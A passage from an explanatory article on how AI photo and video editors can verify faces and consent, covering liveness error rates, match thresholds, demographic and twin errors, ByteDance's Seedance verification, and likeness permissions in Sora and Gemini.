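The check stops 95% of the attackers, but fewer than 1 in 20 of the people it refuses are attackers, because honest users heavily outnumber them. If the editor banned everyone who failed, it would ban about 21 honest people for each attacker. The check is still useful because it reduces the share of attackers from 1 in 1,000 applicants to about 1 in 20,000 enrolled users.

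A BPCER of 2% is plausible, but the rate depends heavily on the conditions. Howard and colleagues tested nine commercial passive checks on selfies of 634 volunteers taken on three models of phone. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of honest users. Seven systems rejected fewer than 3% of honest users on all three phones in office lighting with staff guiding the volunteers, four did when volunteers followed an automatic capture process on their own, and only one did in low light.

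From these results, the researchers estimated that a system with a BPCER of 1.4% in the office would have one of 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. At 5.4%, the photo editor would refuse about 54,000 honest users, and attackers would make up fewer than 2% of its refusals. Following Google's advice to avoid dim lighting may therefore prevent failed enrolments as well as poor avatars.

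### Why retries need a limit

Honest people who fail will want to try again, but so will attackers. If an attacker has a 5% chance of passing on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of passing at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. In the example, about 226 attackers would enrol instead of 50. With 14 tries, an attacker would have a better than even chance of passing.

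If tries are independent, allowing a second one would reduce the number of honest people refused from about 20,000 to 400, but raise the number of successful attackers from 50 to about 98. Many services would probably accept this tradeoff. Further tries would help few more honest users but keep helping attackers, so it makes sense to stop after two or three and offer another route, such as human review.

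Real tries are not independent, so 400 is optimistic. Someone in a dark room, for example, will probably fail again for the same reason. Attackers can also learn which fakes work. ISO/IEC illustrate this with two systems tested on ten kinds of fake. One detects 85% of attacks of every kind, while the other detects all attacks of nine kinds and none of the tenth, for a better average of 90%. But an attacker who discovers the tenth kind will get past the second system every time, and a limit on retries won't stop someone who already knows which fake works. The standard therefore requires a separate APCER for each kind of fake, because an average of 5% across all kinds could hide one that always works.

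The limit also has to apply across accounts, since an attacker who runs out of tries can open another account. NIST recommends device fingerprinting, which recognises a device by its hardware and software, partly to catch duplicate enrolments. Google lets avatar users select "Retake" at any time, and its instructions give no limit.

### A live person with somebody else's photo

Suppose Colin signs up for a photo editor that checks only liveness. He sits in good light, reads the numbers and passes. Then he uploads a photo of a colleague and asks the editor to change the expression.

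The liveness check correctly passed Colin, because he is a live person and was in front of the camera. He didn't use a mask or inject a video, so he doesn't count towards the APCER and would pass even if that rate were zero. The check only examined his recording, so it gives the service no information about the photo.

A liveness check matters for a service that later compares faces. Without one, Colin could enrol his colleague's face by holding her profile picture up to the camera. Her photos would then match his account, and the editor would treat them as pictures of him.

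A liveness check also doesn't show that the person being recorded has agreed to anything. Colin could hand his phone to his grandmother and ask her to read out some numbers. She would follow the prompts correctly and might not know that she was enrolling her face.

HeyGen, which makes video avatars, requires most customers to submit a live recording of a person reading a consent text exactly as written, according to its guide *Recording your consent video*. The customer can send the request to the phone of the person the avatar will depict. HeyGen also lists "Different Person" among the common problems with these recordings, which suggests that it compares the speaker with the person in the avatar footage.

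If Colin's grandmother had to read such a statement aloud, she would at least hear what she was agreeing to. A fixed statement is easier to forge in advance than random numbers, but a service could ask for both in the same recording. HeyGen lets its enterprise customers upload the statement as a file, which loses the benefit of a live recording. HeyGen's procedure is for creating avatars, so a photo editor would need to adapt it for pictures that users upload later.

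## Matching an uploaded face to a verified account

Colin's liveness check did not verify whose face was in the photo he uploaded, which was of a colleague. Face matching compares the uploaded photo with the enrolled face, but the service has to decide how similar the two must be. That threshold affects how many people the service blocks from editing their own photos and how many photos of other people it accepts.

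### From a photo to a score

The software first finds the faces in the photo. For each face, it locates points such as the corners of the eyes, then rotates, resizes and crops the picture so that the eyes fall in about the same place. A neural network turns the cropped face into a template, which is a list of typically several hundred numbers. Its developers have trained it on many photos of each person, adjusting it until photos of the same person give similar templates and photos of different people give dissimilar ones.

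A common way to compare two templates is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely the arrows point in the same direction:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and |a| is the length of arrow a. Suppose templates had only three numbers, and Ruth's enrolled template were (0.6, 0.8, 0). A new photo of her gives (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a photo of her classmate gives (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three arrows have length 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing. Ruth's photo scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the classmate's scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the service accepts scores of 0.7 or more, it allows the edit to Ruth's photo and blocks the edit to her classmate's.

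Similarity scores are not probabilities, and each developer chooses its own scale, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). A score of 0.96 therefore does not mean a 96% chance that the photo shows Ruth. Two algorithms in NIST's charts have thresholds of about 31 and 228, although NIST set both to the same nominal error rate. When a service moves to a new recognition model, or sometimes just a new version, it has to choose its threshold again. It usually has to recompute everyone's template too, so it must either keep the enrolment recordings or ask users to enrol again.

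### What moving the threshold does

The false match rate (FMR) is how often a comparison of pictures of two different people scores at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is how often a comparison of two pictures of the same person scores below it. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR.

In this invented example, a photo editor receives a million uploads, of which 900,000 are photos of the uploader and 100,000 are photos of someone else. The second group consists of 1,000 photos of a close lookalike, such as a sister, and 99,000 of people with no special resemblance to the uploader. The middle row of the table is a plausible setting, and the other two rows show what might happen if the service loosened or tightened it. All the rates are illustrative.

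| Threshold | FNMR | FMR, strangers | Match rate, lookalikes | Owners refused | Strangers accepted | Lookalikes accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Looser | 0.2% | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 1,800 | 99 | 200 |
| Middle | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 9,000 | 1 | 50 |
| Stricter | 4% | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 36,000 | 0 | 10 |

At the middle setting, the editor refuses 9,000 photos that people uploaded of themselves and accepts about 51 photos of other people, only one of which shows a stranger. The stricter setting would block about 41 more photos of other people, but it would also refuse another 27,000 photos that people uploaded of themselves. That would be a poor tradeoff for haircuts and new backgrounds, but it might be a good one for an edit that changes someone's clothes. Because each request specifies the edit, the service could use a different threshold for each kind.

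At the middle setting, about one in twelve refusals wrongly rejects an account owner's photo of themselves. In the liveness example, nearly everyone the check refused was honest. The share of wrongful refusals is lower here because photos of other people make up a tenth of the uploads, while attackers made up only a thousandth of the enrolments.

### What NIST measures

The best published figures come from NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test until 2023. Companies and universities submit algorithms, and NIST runs them all on the same photos. The one-to-one track covers six scenarios, including visa photos, mugshots and border-crossing photos, according to the biometrics company Neurotechnology.

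An FNMR of 1% is no longer hard to reach for photos like these. When Biometric Update covered the results in March 2026, the track had more than 350 algorithms. One from Iris ID, which ranked 112th on pairs of border photos, failed to match 1.08% of the genuine pairs at a threshold that NIST sets to allow one false match in a million. It was roughly as likely as the invented editor to refuse an owner, and a tenth as likely to accept a stranger.

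People at a border crossing, though, face the camera and try to be recognised. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) reports that its lowest error rates come from cooperative mugshots taken with an attendant present, and that accuracy falls with webcam pictures and unposed "wild" images. Ruth's beach photo, with the sun behind her and hair across her face, is one of the harder images. For ordinary personal photos, a 1% FNMR at such a strict threshold may well be optimistic.

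### Differences by age, sex and origin

An average FMR can hide large differences between groups. NIST examined an algorithm from Innovatrics, one of the more accurate developers in the evaluation, at a threshold meant to give about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. For Polish men aged 20 to 35, NIST found about one false match in 16,000. For Kenyan women aged 20 or under, the rate was one in 200, and for Nigerian women over 65, it was one in 72.

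Each of these figures comes from comparing two people of the same sex, age group and country of birth. Such comparisons suit an own-face rule quite well, because many photos people upload of others presumably show friends and relatives of similar age and background. If Nigerian women over 65 uploaded 1,000 photos of unrelated women from the same group, about 14 would pass. If young Polish men uploaded 1,000 photos of unrelated men from their own group, most likely none would.

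A false match lets the uploader edit a photo of someone else without that person's permission. With a single threshold for everyone, an elderly Nigerian woman's acquaintances could do this to her more easily than a young Polish man's acquaintances could do it to him. She would get no error message or other sign that the check worked less well for her.

NIST found these differences even in good frontal portraits, so better cameras would not solve the problem. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false matches mainly to similar anatomy, and explains that an algorithm can give one group systematically higher scores if it was trained on images of too few people from that group.

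False non-matches depend much more on the photo. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and if the camera isn't adjusted for a very tall or short person, it records the face at an angle. Users notice these errors because the service refuses their own photos.

NIST suggests setting the threshold for whichever group has the highest false match rate. That would better protect the elderly women but refuse more owners in every group. An algorithm with smaller differences between groups seems preferable where one is available, and buyers can compare algorithms using NIST's tables, which give the ratio between each algorithm's worst and best groups.

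### Relatives and twins

The 5% match rate for lookalikes in the invented example may be too low for close family. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) tested algorithms on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. Some images came from immigration records and the rest from an annual twins festival, where the researchers knew which pairs were identical.

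Five of the most accurate face recognition algorithms accepted identical twins as the same person in more than 99% of comparisons, even with each threshold set to give one false match in 10,000 among ordinary people of the same sex. They accepted same-sex fraternal twins in 78% to 85% of comparisons, and different-sex twins in 3% to 16%.

Fraternal twins share about half their genes, as other siblings do, so the middle range suggests that siblings may also match each other, though it doesn't show how often. The researchers excluded festival photos of siblings, parents and children, and they compared twins photographed on the same day, whereas siblings usually differ in age. A sister two years older than Ruth might match her far less than 78% of the time, but I would not count on a figure as low as 5%.

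The check can't tell identical twins apart. If ten of the million uploads showed the uploader's identical twin, about ten would pass, compared with one of the 99,000 strangers. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because twins score nearly as high as two photos of one person. Hanaoka and colleagues concluded that a threshold strict enough to separate twins would reject too many genuine pairs to be useful. The algorithms that were best at recognising everyone else did no better with twins.

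Skin texture might eventually distinguish them. The researchers mention a patented method that uses it and needs about 120 pixels between the eyes, which many phone photos have. But many recognition networks shrink the picture before analysing it, which discards the detail.

Relatives therefore matter more than strangers for a rule that lets people edit only their own face. People also have more photos of their relatives and more occasions to edit them. Often the relative would be delighted, but brothers sometimes humiliate each other, and face matching does little to protect them from that.

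### ByteDance's scheme for Seedance 2.0

ByteDance compares uploads to its video model, Seedance 2.0, with a verified face. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reports that ByteDance restricted the model in February 2026, within three days of its release. TechNode reported a ban on all realistic photos of people, but Sixth Tone describes a block on direct uploads of celebrity faces and an identity check for users who wanted to generate videos of themselves. ByteDance later added the verified route, but customers must still register a reference photo with a realistic face first, because the photo fails if they send it straight to the model.

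Suppose Colin wants Ruth in one of his short films. He starts a verification session and sends her the link. *Portrait*, by another reseller, AllToken, describes a version in which the link works for about two minutes. Ruth opens it on her phone, logs in to her own account with Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud service, and completes the liveness check. ByteDance then creates a group that represents her. Colin can't create this group by hand because only a completed face scan produces one.

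Next, Colin uploads pictures of Ruth to her group. According to APIYI, a group may hold only one person, and ByteDance checks every picture against the verified face. Side views, blurred pictures and pictures with several people fail. An accepted picture gets its own asset ID after about 13 seconds, and Colin puts that ID in his video request.

Video has to meet a harder test because ByteDance samples a clip once a second and every sampled frame must pass. If each sampled frame of a 15-second clip independently had a 1% chance of failing, about 14% of genuine clips would fail. The true figure is probably lower, since neighbouring frames look alike, but it still makes sense to upload a short, steady clip.

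A reader of ComfyUI's announcement asked whether showing their own face to the webcam would get a photo of their grandmother approved. It should not if every upload is compared with the verified face, because the grandmother's photo would fail unless the two looked very alike. She would have to complete the scan herself.

ByteDance's check verifies the subject, but the uploader can be someone else. AllToken lets one customer keep up to 50 active groups, so Colin could work with Ruth and 49 other people. A photo editor could limit users to their own faces by allowing each account one group and requiring the account holder to do the scan.

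The scheme also does most of its checking at registration. APIYI's customers share a single Volcengine account, and APIYI warns them to keep asset IDs secret because Volcengine cannot tell which customer is entitled to use an ID. If Ruth's ID leaked, another customer could generate videos of her, and no face comparison would stop it. AllToken describes an error that blocks customers from using one another's IDs, so a reseller can add this control itself.

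Ruth's protection depends on which service a user accesses the model through. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that ByteDance's video editor CapCut blocks input images with real faces. When an input contains a face, the reseller Venice asks for an attestation, and the customer must return three confirmations before the request can proceed.

None of the guides from ComfyUI, APIYI and AllToken gives a threshold or an error rate. The scheme accepts still photos but produces video. A photo editor could run the same face comparison before each edit.

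### Childhood photos and heavy make-up

Suppose Ruth, who is 30, wants to restore the colours in a photo of herself at six. Face matching will probably fail to match it to her. NIST lists long gaps between photos and substantial changes in appearance among the causes of missed matches, and both apply when a childhood photo is compared with an adult's face.

Lowering the service's match threshold for photos of children seems unwise. The service cannot determine from the picture whether the six-year-old is Ruth as a child or Ruth's daughter now, and a family resemblance could be enough for the daughter's photo to pass the lower threshold. A wrong acceptance could also do the most harm when the photo shows a child. It would be safer to refuse the match and allow only repairs that leave the face unchanged, such as fixing faded colours.

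Heavy make-up can also push a genuine photo below the threshold. In a comment on ComfyUI's announcement, a visual effects producer asked whether he would need to call an actor back for every picture at a different age, with or without make-up, or in glasses or a hat. According to APIYI, an actor can keep the same group in different styling, so the actor would not need a new liveness check. Each picture still has to match, though, and may be rejected if the make-up changes the actor's face too much.

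A service could let users enrol several looks. Ruth might record herself with and without stage make-up, and the editor would accept a photo that matched either recording. But each extra template gives strangers another chance to match. With five templates per user, a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 would rise to as much as 1 in 20,000, and at that rate about five of the 99,000 strangers in the invented example would pass. That risk may be acceptable for drag performers and actors, who would otherwise be unable to edit many of their own photos.

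### Photos with several faces

A group photo needs a rule about which faces must match, because checking only that the uploader is in the photo doesn't protect the other people in it. Colin could take a selfie with a colleague and ask the editor to change only the colleague's expression, and the check would pass because Colin is in the photo.

ByteDance avoids the problem by refusing pictures with more than one person. That is simple and safe, but it would exclude a large part of most people's photo libraries. A photo editor could instead apply the rule to each face. If Ruth uploads a picture of herself with three friends, the editor finds the four faces, identifies hers and lets her change only that face. It locks the pixels of the other three, or compares them before and after the edit.

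This requires four face templates, three of them from people who may never have enrolled, and privacy law restricts that kind of processing. The method also can't protect a friend in the background whose face is too small or blurred for the software to detect, although such a face is also harder to misuse.

### Does the result need checking too?

Matching an uploaded face to a verified account confirms that the photo shows the account holder, but the user can still ask the editor to produce someone else's face. For example, a user could upload a matching selfie and ask to look like a well-known politician, or attach a second person's picture and ask for that person's face on her own body.

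Models increasingly accept many references at once, so a service needs to check every attachment, not only the main picture. Seedance, for example, takes up to nine images, three videos and three audio clips, according to ComfyUI. Audio needs a separate check, because a face comparison cannot establish whose voice is in a recording.

The politician is a harder case, because her face comes from the model's training and the service has no attachment to inspect. The service could compare the finished picture with Ruth's template and discard it if the face is no longer hers. In the invented example, a second comparison with the same 1% FNMR would raise the number of owners refused from 9,000 to 17,910. The increase would be larger in practice, since people use these tools to change how they look. Harmless edits that show Ruth at eighty, as a cartoon or in tiger face paint might all fail the comparison.

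Alternatively, the service could check whether the output resembles somebody it should protect. ByteDance's international cloud service, BytePlus, has a filter that can block outputs resembling public figures, according to Yingtu AI's *Seedance 2.0 Human Face* (2026). This works only for a limited list of famous people, so it can't protect Ruth's classmate.

Matching every face in the inputs and screening the output for public figures seems enough for most edits. It would be worth also comparing the output with the owner's template when the user asks for a different person or when the output contains a face that was not in any of the inputs.

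### What an identity document adds

A service can restrict users to editing their own faces without knowing their legal names, but a passport or driving licence links a face to a legal name. The service reads the document, checks that it is genuine and compares its photo with the live recording.

An identity document gives the service a photo from a source other than the user, which makes it harder to enrol a face under somebody else's name. It also supplies a date of birth, so the service can apply stricter rules to children, and a name, so it can act against a user who breaks the rules. If two accounts claim the same face, the documents may help settle which claim is true.

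An identity document doesn't improve the comparison of later uploads, which still depends on the template and the threshold. It also helps less with identical twins than one might expect, because software that can't distinguish Ruth from her twin sister will also match the sister to Ruth's passport.

Logging in to an account is weaker evidence of identity than showing a document. APIYI claims that the actor's Volcengine login and live scan lock down "portrait-rights ownership at the source". Together they show that a live person with access to an account took part, but whether they establish that person's name depends on what Volcengine asked for when the person opened the account.

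Requiring a passport from everyone who uses a selfie editor seems excessive. It would exclude people without documents and create a valuable store of identity documents, while the editor rarely needs the information in them. It makes more sense to ask for a passport when something has gone wrong, such as a dispute over whose face is in a photo.

### Finding out whether a face has already enrolled

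A service may want to stop people from enrolling the same face in two accounts. Otherwise, a banned user could return under a new email address. An impostor might also have enrolled Ruth's face before she did, and she would want to know.

Face matching can't detect this, because it compares an upload only with the account's template. To find out whether Ruth's face is already in the system, the service has to compare it with everyone's. This is a face search, also called one-to-many or 1:N, and its errors grow with the number of people enrolled.

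Suppose that 10 million people have enrolled and that the false match rate is one in a million, a tenth of the rate in the earlier example. A newcomer who has never used the service will have about 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 false matches. The chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000, so almost every honest newcomer would look like a duplicate. Enrolling all 10 million users would have required comparing about 50 trillion pairs of faces and produced about 50 million false matches. To flag only one honest newcomer in a hundred, the service would need a false match rate of one in a billion.

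Differences between groups grow in the same way. NIST gives a made-up example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which women falsely match each other once in 100,000 comparisons and men once in 10 million. By its simple estimate, a search for a new woman has a 20% chance of a false hit, 25 times the 0.8% chance for a new man, even though women make up only a fifth of the database.

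These calculations assume that the software compares the uploaded face separately with every enrolled face and that the comparisons are independent. Many systems work this way. Others organise the templates into an index or adjust each score using the rest of the database, and NIST notes that their false hits may stop increasing as the database grows. Removing one person from an index may not be simple, which matters if users should be able to withdraw.

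Searches are good at finding people who are in the database, at least with good photos. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that in 2023 an algorithm from Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of 12 million faces in the mugshot category. False alarms are the bigger obstacle for a photo editor. Human reviewers could check the hits, but if 10,000 newcomers a day each produced ten hits, the reviewers would have to judge 100,000 pairs of similar faces daily.

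A narrower search, which compares newcomers only with the 10,000 people the service has banned, is more practical. At the same false match rate, it flags about one honest newcomer in a hundred, which reviewers can handle. This would catch returning offenders, but it would not detect an impostor who had enrolled Ruth's face. To check for that, Ruth could request a full search, and reviewers would examine the ten or so hits.

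If Ruth's identical twin enrolled after her, a full search would still almost certainly report the twin as a duplicate, and a reviewer comparing the two faces might agree. Identity documents would help here, because two passports with the same date of birth and different first names are good evidence of two people.

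## Permissions that let other people use a likeness

An own-face rule would stop Colin from putting Ruth on a birthday card, because her face isn't the one on his account. Ruth could make an exception for him with a likeness permission, a setting that an enrolled person uses to let others generate images or videos of them. A service can store the permission as a record with five fields: whose face it covers, who may use that face, for what content, until when, and what happens if the permission is withdrawn.

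Ruth filled in most of these fields when she gave Colin access but left the content field empty, so he can ask for anything the editor allows.

Most of the fields are easy to enforce. When Colin asks for a picture of Ruth, the service looks for a record with her face and his account and checks the date. The content field is much harder to enforce, because software has to predict whether Ruth would accept a picture of "Ruth asleep at her desk".

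The table compares four real arrangements. The Sora column is based on OpenAI's *Characters*, which describes the cameo feature under its later name, and the Gemini column is based on Google's instructions. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026) describes the licensing sites, Chinese companies that connect people willing to rent out their faces with makers of AI dramas and adverts. *As AI Takes Over Micro-Dramas, Will Actors Have to Sell Their Likenesses* (Tang, 2026) reports the bulk licence, a deal in the same market.

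| Field | Sora characters | Gemini avatars | Chinese licensing sites | Bulk licence in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose face | The enrolled user's | The enrolled user's (adults only) | A user's, after a real-name check | 50 people's |
| Who may use it | Only the owner, approved people, mutual followers, or everyone | Named Google users who accept | A buyer the subject accepts | The buyer |
| For what content | The owner's written instructions, plus an optional Strict mode | No setting described | Roles and scenes the subject allows, on some sites | One drama |
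| Until when | Until the owner revokes it | An optional end date for each person | One use or one project | Forever |
| On withdrawal | No new videos, and the owner can delete existing ones | No new content, but existing content stays | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

A photo editor could offer both end dates and content settings. Of these, Gemini has only the first, and Sora had only the second, as far as OpenAI describes its settings.

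### OpenAI's cameo feature, from launch to closure

Sora launched on 30 September 2025. To appear in its videos, users recorded a short clip of their face and voice, then chose one of four levels of access to the resulting likeness, called a cameo. If they chose the mutual followers level, the group with access could grow without any change to the setting. For example, a user who followed a new acquaintance back would also give that person the use of their face.

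The levels controlled who could use a cameo but not what they could do with it. According to Mashable, a person who had opened their cameo to the whole app could at first be shown doing almost anything. The best-known example was OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who let everyone use his. Users made videos of him stealing content and computer chips, according to PetaPixel's *People Are Making AI Videos of Sam Altman Stealing Content* (2025). RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025) describes others that showed him shoplifting or wearing a Nazi uniform.

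Owners had some control over a video after it was made. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported on launch day that owners would be notified when someone used their cameo and could approve the use or delete the video. OpenAI later described reviewing and deleting videos, but did not mention an approval step. Owners could see other people's drafts that used their cameo, and nobody could download a draft containing a cameo, so an owner who looked in time could delete a video before it left the app. However, users got around this by recording clips and sharing them outside the app.

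Within about a week of the launch, OpenAI added limits on content in response to a stream of offensive and defamatory videos. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, announced that owners could now write instructions for their cameo. Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming?* quotes one of his examples, "don't put me in videos that involve political commentary". Another example banned a particular word. Owners could also ask for things they wanted, such as always wearing a felt hat.

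Written instructions suit people who know what they want to avoid and can put it into words. Strict mode, an optional setting, required less effort from the owner. It limited large changes to their appearance, was meant to keep them out of embarrassing scenes, and kept traits such as religion and gender presentation broadly the same. OpenAI's page is inconsistent about whether strict mode also applied to people the owner followed, who may well include a hostile friend or former partner.

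It is hard to tell how well these limits worked. Peebles promised to keep making the restrictions more robust, according to *Sora provides better control over videos featuring your AI self*, whose writer expected people to find ways around them. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* notes that OpenAI's March 2026 safety post describes the controls without any outside evaluation. It would help to know the share of requests that broke an owner's instructions but still produced a video, and the share of harmless requests that the instructions blocked.

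OpenAI's rule was stricter for living public figures than for photos of family and friends. Sora was supposed to block any depiction of a living public figure who had not recorded a cameo. The block failed for Bryan Cranston, and OpenAI then promised to respond "expeditiously" to complaints, as MacRumors reported.

Unlike living people, dead people such as John F. Kennedy and Michael Jackson could be depicted in users' videos without prior permission. After users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI paused depictions of him and said that representatives of a dead person could ask it to exclude that person's likeness. OpenAI also described this option as being for the "recently deceased", which could have ruled out requests from distant descendants. Fortune (2025) found it unclear whom OpenAI would count as a public or historical figure, and whether families would have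 to make their requests case by case.

OpenAI later extended cameos to pets and objects. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora*, each of these had its own permissions, so Ruth could have let everyone use her cat while keeping her own face private. Just before the extension, Cameo, an app that sells personal videos from celebrities, had sued OpenAI over the name. By March 2026 OpenAI was calling the whole feature "characters", probably because of the lawsuit, though OpenAI gave no reason in its March post.

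The feature ended when Sora closed on 26 April 2026. The closure stopped people from making new videos with a character, but it could not remove copies that people had already posted elsewhere.

### Google's avatar sharing

Google was more cautious at first. According to Android Authority's *Gemini could make avatars even better by letting you share them* (2026), users could make Gemini videos only with their own avatar in July 2026, but the app contained signs that sharing was coming. Google added sharing at the end of October. *Google makes Gemini’s AI avatars social* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes how friends can tag each other in prompts to make images and videos of the whole group.

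As with Ruth and Colin, the owner shares access by sending an invitation to a Gmail address, and the other person has to accept it. The owner can see who has access, change or remove each person's end date, and revoke anyone's access. Google has no equivalent of Sora's "everyone" level, so a stranger can get access only if the owner invites them. That restriction alone would have prevented most of what happened to Altman.

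The end date is useful because people forget which permissions they have given, and removing a friend's access can feel unfriendly even when the reason for sharing has passed. If Ruth sets Colin's access to end the day after the party, it lapses without either of them having to do anything.

Google's avatar sharing covers still images as well as video, so it is the closest of these systems to what a photo editor would need. An avatar also includes the owner's voice, so a friend who is given access to make a birthday card could also use it to make a talking video. Google's instructions don't describe a way to share only the face. Making a video with an avatar requires a paid plan, and avatars are currently unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

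Google's system is weakest after the friend accepts the shared avatar. Its instructions describe no content settings for the avatar, no notification when somebody uses it, and no page where the owner can see the results. One of Google's sample prompts asks Gemini to show the user "and @Dave doing a silly dance". Google's general content rules would still apply, but Dave, who has shared his avatar, would apparently have to rely on his friends to show him what they had made. Sora gave owners much better oversight, but people making videos could not keep even a draft private from the person in it.

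### Does one permission cover every picture?

When Ruth approved Colin, she agreed that he could depict her, but she did not agree to any particular picture, because none existed yet. Her permission covers whatever he later types, whereas an actor can read the script before taking a part, and someone sitting for a portrait knows roughly how they are posing.

There is a reasonable argument that general permission is enough. Ruth is an adult, she knows that the tool can put her in almost any scene, and she has chosen people whose judgment she trusts. Friends already rely on this kind of permission when they borrow each other's clothes or tell stories about each other at weddings. If one of them abuses it, Ruth can withdraw it. Asking her about every picture would spoil surprises, including the birthday card, and would be too formal for a group of friends. People who open their likeness to everyone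 chose that setting when safer ones were available.

The argument depends on Ruth knowing roughly what people will make. Scientific American's *Jake Paul’s Sora Stunt Previews Risks and Rewards of a Deepfake Marketplace* points out that a person can consent to being duplicated and still be harmed by malicious prompts or selective editing.

Humiliating pictures are the simplest case. Ruth might laugh at a picture of herself falling into a cake but be distressed by one of herself crying at work, even if the same approved friend made both. The harm also depends on who is shown. Altman could dismiss a fake shoplifting video because millions of people knew that Sora users were making them. A shop assistant whose manager saw the same kind of video of her might have to prove that it was fake.

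Even a careful person who lets others use their likeness may not foresee sexualised uses. The journalist Katie Notopoulos opened her Sora cameo to everyone, and a stranger made a video in which she appeared pregnant. She found many videos of women with large pregnant bellies on his profile and realised that it was fetish content. Willison (2025), in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, calls the problem seemingly intractable because there are so many fetishes that it is hard to imagine a classifier that could protect people from all of them.

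Fetish videos are hard to filter because there are many fetishes and because a single video can look innocent. A video of a pregnant woman contains no nudity, and a couple might make an identical one to announce a baby. The rest of the stranger's profile revealed his purpose, but a filter that judged each video separately would miss that. A service could look for accounts that keep making the same kind of picture of different people, but it would have to monitor what its users make and would still miss the first few pictures.

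Political content raises a different objection because it attributes opinions to the subject. If Colin makes a realistic picture of Ruth holding a placard for a party she despises, people who see it may believe that she supports the party. The picture doesn't mock her or show anything indecent, and nothing about the placard would trigger a content filter. A general permission to depict Ruth shouldn't cover pictures that attribute political opinions to her.

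People who chose the open setting accepted a risk, which is different from agreeing to the result. Someone who lends out a car accepts that it may come back scratched, but the borrower still ought to apologise for the scratch. Likewise, Notopoulos took a risk, but the stranger was still wrong to use her face as he did. The general permission therefore seems adequate for mild pictures made by a few people who know the subject well enough to guess what she would mind, but it is a poor basis for letting strangers do as they like.

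### What each kind of control asks of the subject

Ruth can give a general permission in a minute, and it takes no effort to maintain. The drawbacks come later and unpredictably, when she finds a picture she hates.

Limits by type of content take more thought at the start. RMIT's newsletter criticizes Sora's limits for making individuals anticipate the harmful depictions they need to opt out of. Notopoulos, for example, would have had to write "never show me pregnant" before learning why anyone would want to. Strict mode partly answers this objection because the service writes the list, and a photo editor could go further by turning such a mode on by default. Some Chinese licensing sites instead ask people in advance whether they would play villains or appear in death scenes or romances. Answering such questions is easier than writing a list from scratch.

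The limits can also block too many requests. Creative Bloq reported that some Sora users complained that constant warnings had made the app practically useless, although the controls they disliked also covered copyrighted characters.

Approving each picture gives Ruth the most control, but whether she can keep up depends mainly on how many people have access. If she gives permission to 20 friends and each makes five pictures of her a month, reviewing all 100 at 15 seconds each takes her 25 minutes a month. If she opened her likeness to everyone and strangers made 10,000 pictures a day, reviewing each day's pictures would take nearly 42 hours.

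The number of users also affects how well content limits work. Suppose Ruth would object to 1% of the pictures, and the service's filter stops 80% of those. About one unwanted picture would get through every five months from her 20 friends, compared with about 20 every day from the strangers' 10,000 pictures. The strangers' figure would probably be higher, since they are more likely than friends to make pictures she would object to. For most people, choosing the right users will therefore prevent more unwanted pictures than carefully listing banned content.

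The timing of the approval also matters. If Ruth approves the written request, she has to imagine the picture, and the finished version may include changes nobody asked for. If she reviews the finished picture after Colin has seen it, he may already have taken a screenshot. It would be safest to show her the picture first and release it to him only if she agrees. But Colin would have to wait, and Ruth would have to refuse him each time she disliked something, which is awkward between friends and may be frightening if he has threatened her.

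Buyers on the Chinese licensing sites ask to use a person's likeness for a single use or a single project, and that person has 24 hours to accept. The delay matters little because uses are few and each is paid. But the person approves a project rather than each picture in it, so an actor who accepts a role still may not see every scene.

Combining the methods seems sensible for a photo editor. Friends could make ordinary pictures under a general permission, with a strict content setting turned on by default, and Ruth could see everything they made. The editor could ask for her approval before releasing pictures that change her clothes or body, or that show her supporting a cause. She would then have a handful of decisions to make each month. However, the editor would have to recognise which pictures needed her approval, and the video of Notopoulos shows how a harmful picture can look ordinary.

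### What withdrawal can undo

Removing someone's access prevents them from making new pictures. Sora also let people block an account, which stopped its owner from using their character, viewing their profile and messaging them.

Sora let the person shown delete content already stored on the service, while Gemini lets the maker keep it. OpenAI's rule better protects the person shown, but it can be unfair to others. If Colin had made a video of Ruth and three friends, any one of them could have deleted it for everyone. For a still image, a service might remove or replace only the face of the person who withdrew permission, so the others could keep the picture. Google's rule protects Colin's interest in keeping a card that Ruth was happy with at the time, but she has no remedy within the permission system for a picture she never liked.

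Neither policy can affect copies that have left the service. Sora's watermark could help people recognise these copies as AI-generated, but tools for removing it multiplied soon after the launch. If a company has used someone's face to train a model, deleting the photos also does not remove what the model learned from them. An intellectual property lawyer quoted in *Rent your face for AI dramas?* (Li, 2026) warns that the effects of misused facial data may therefore persist after the person withdraws.

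OpenAI wrote in *Launching Sora responsibly* that it aimed to put users "in control of your likeness end-to-end". Its controls came closer to this than Google's, but they applied only within the app. A user who is unsure about someone is better off refusing permission at the start than relying on withdrawing it later.

### Paid licences

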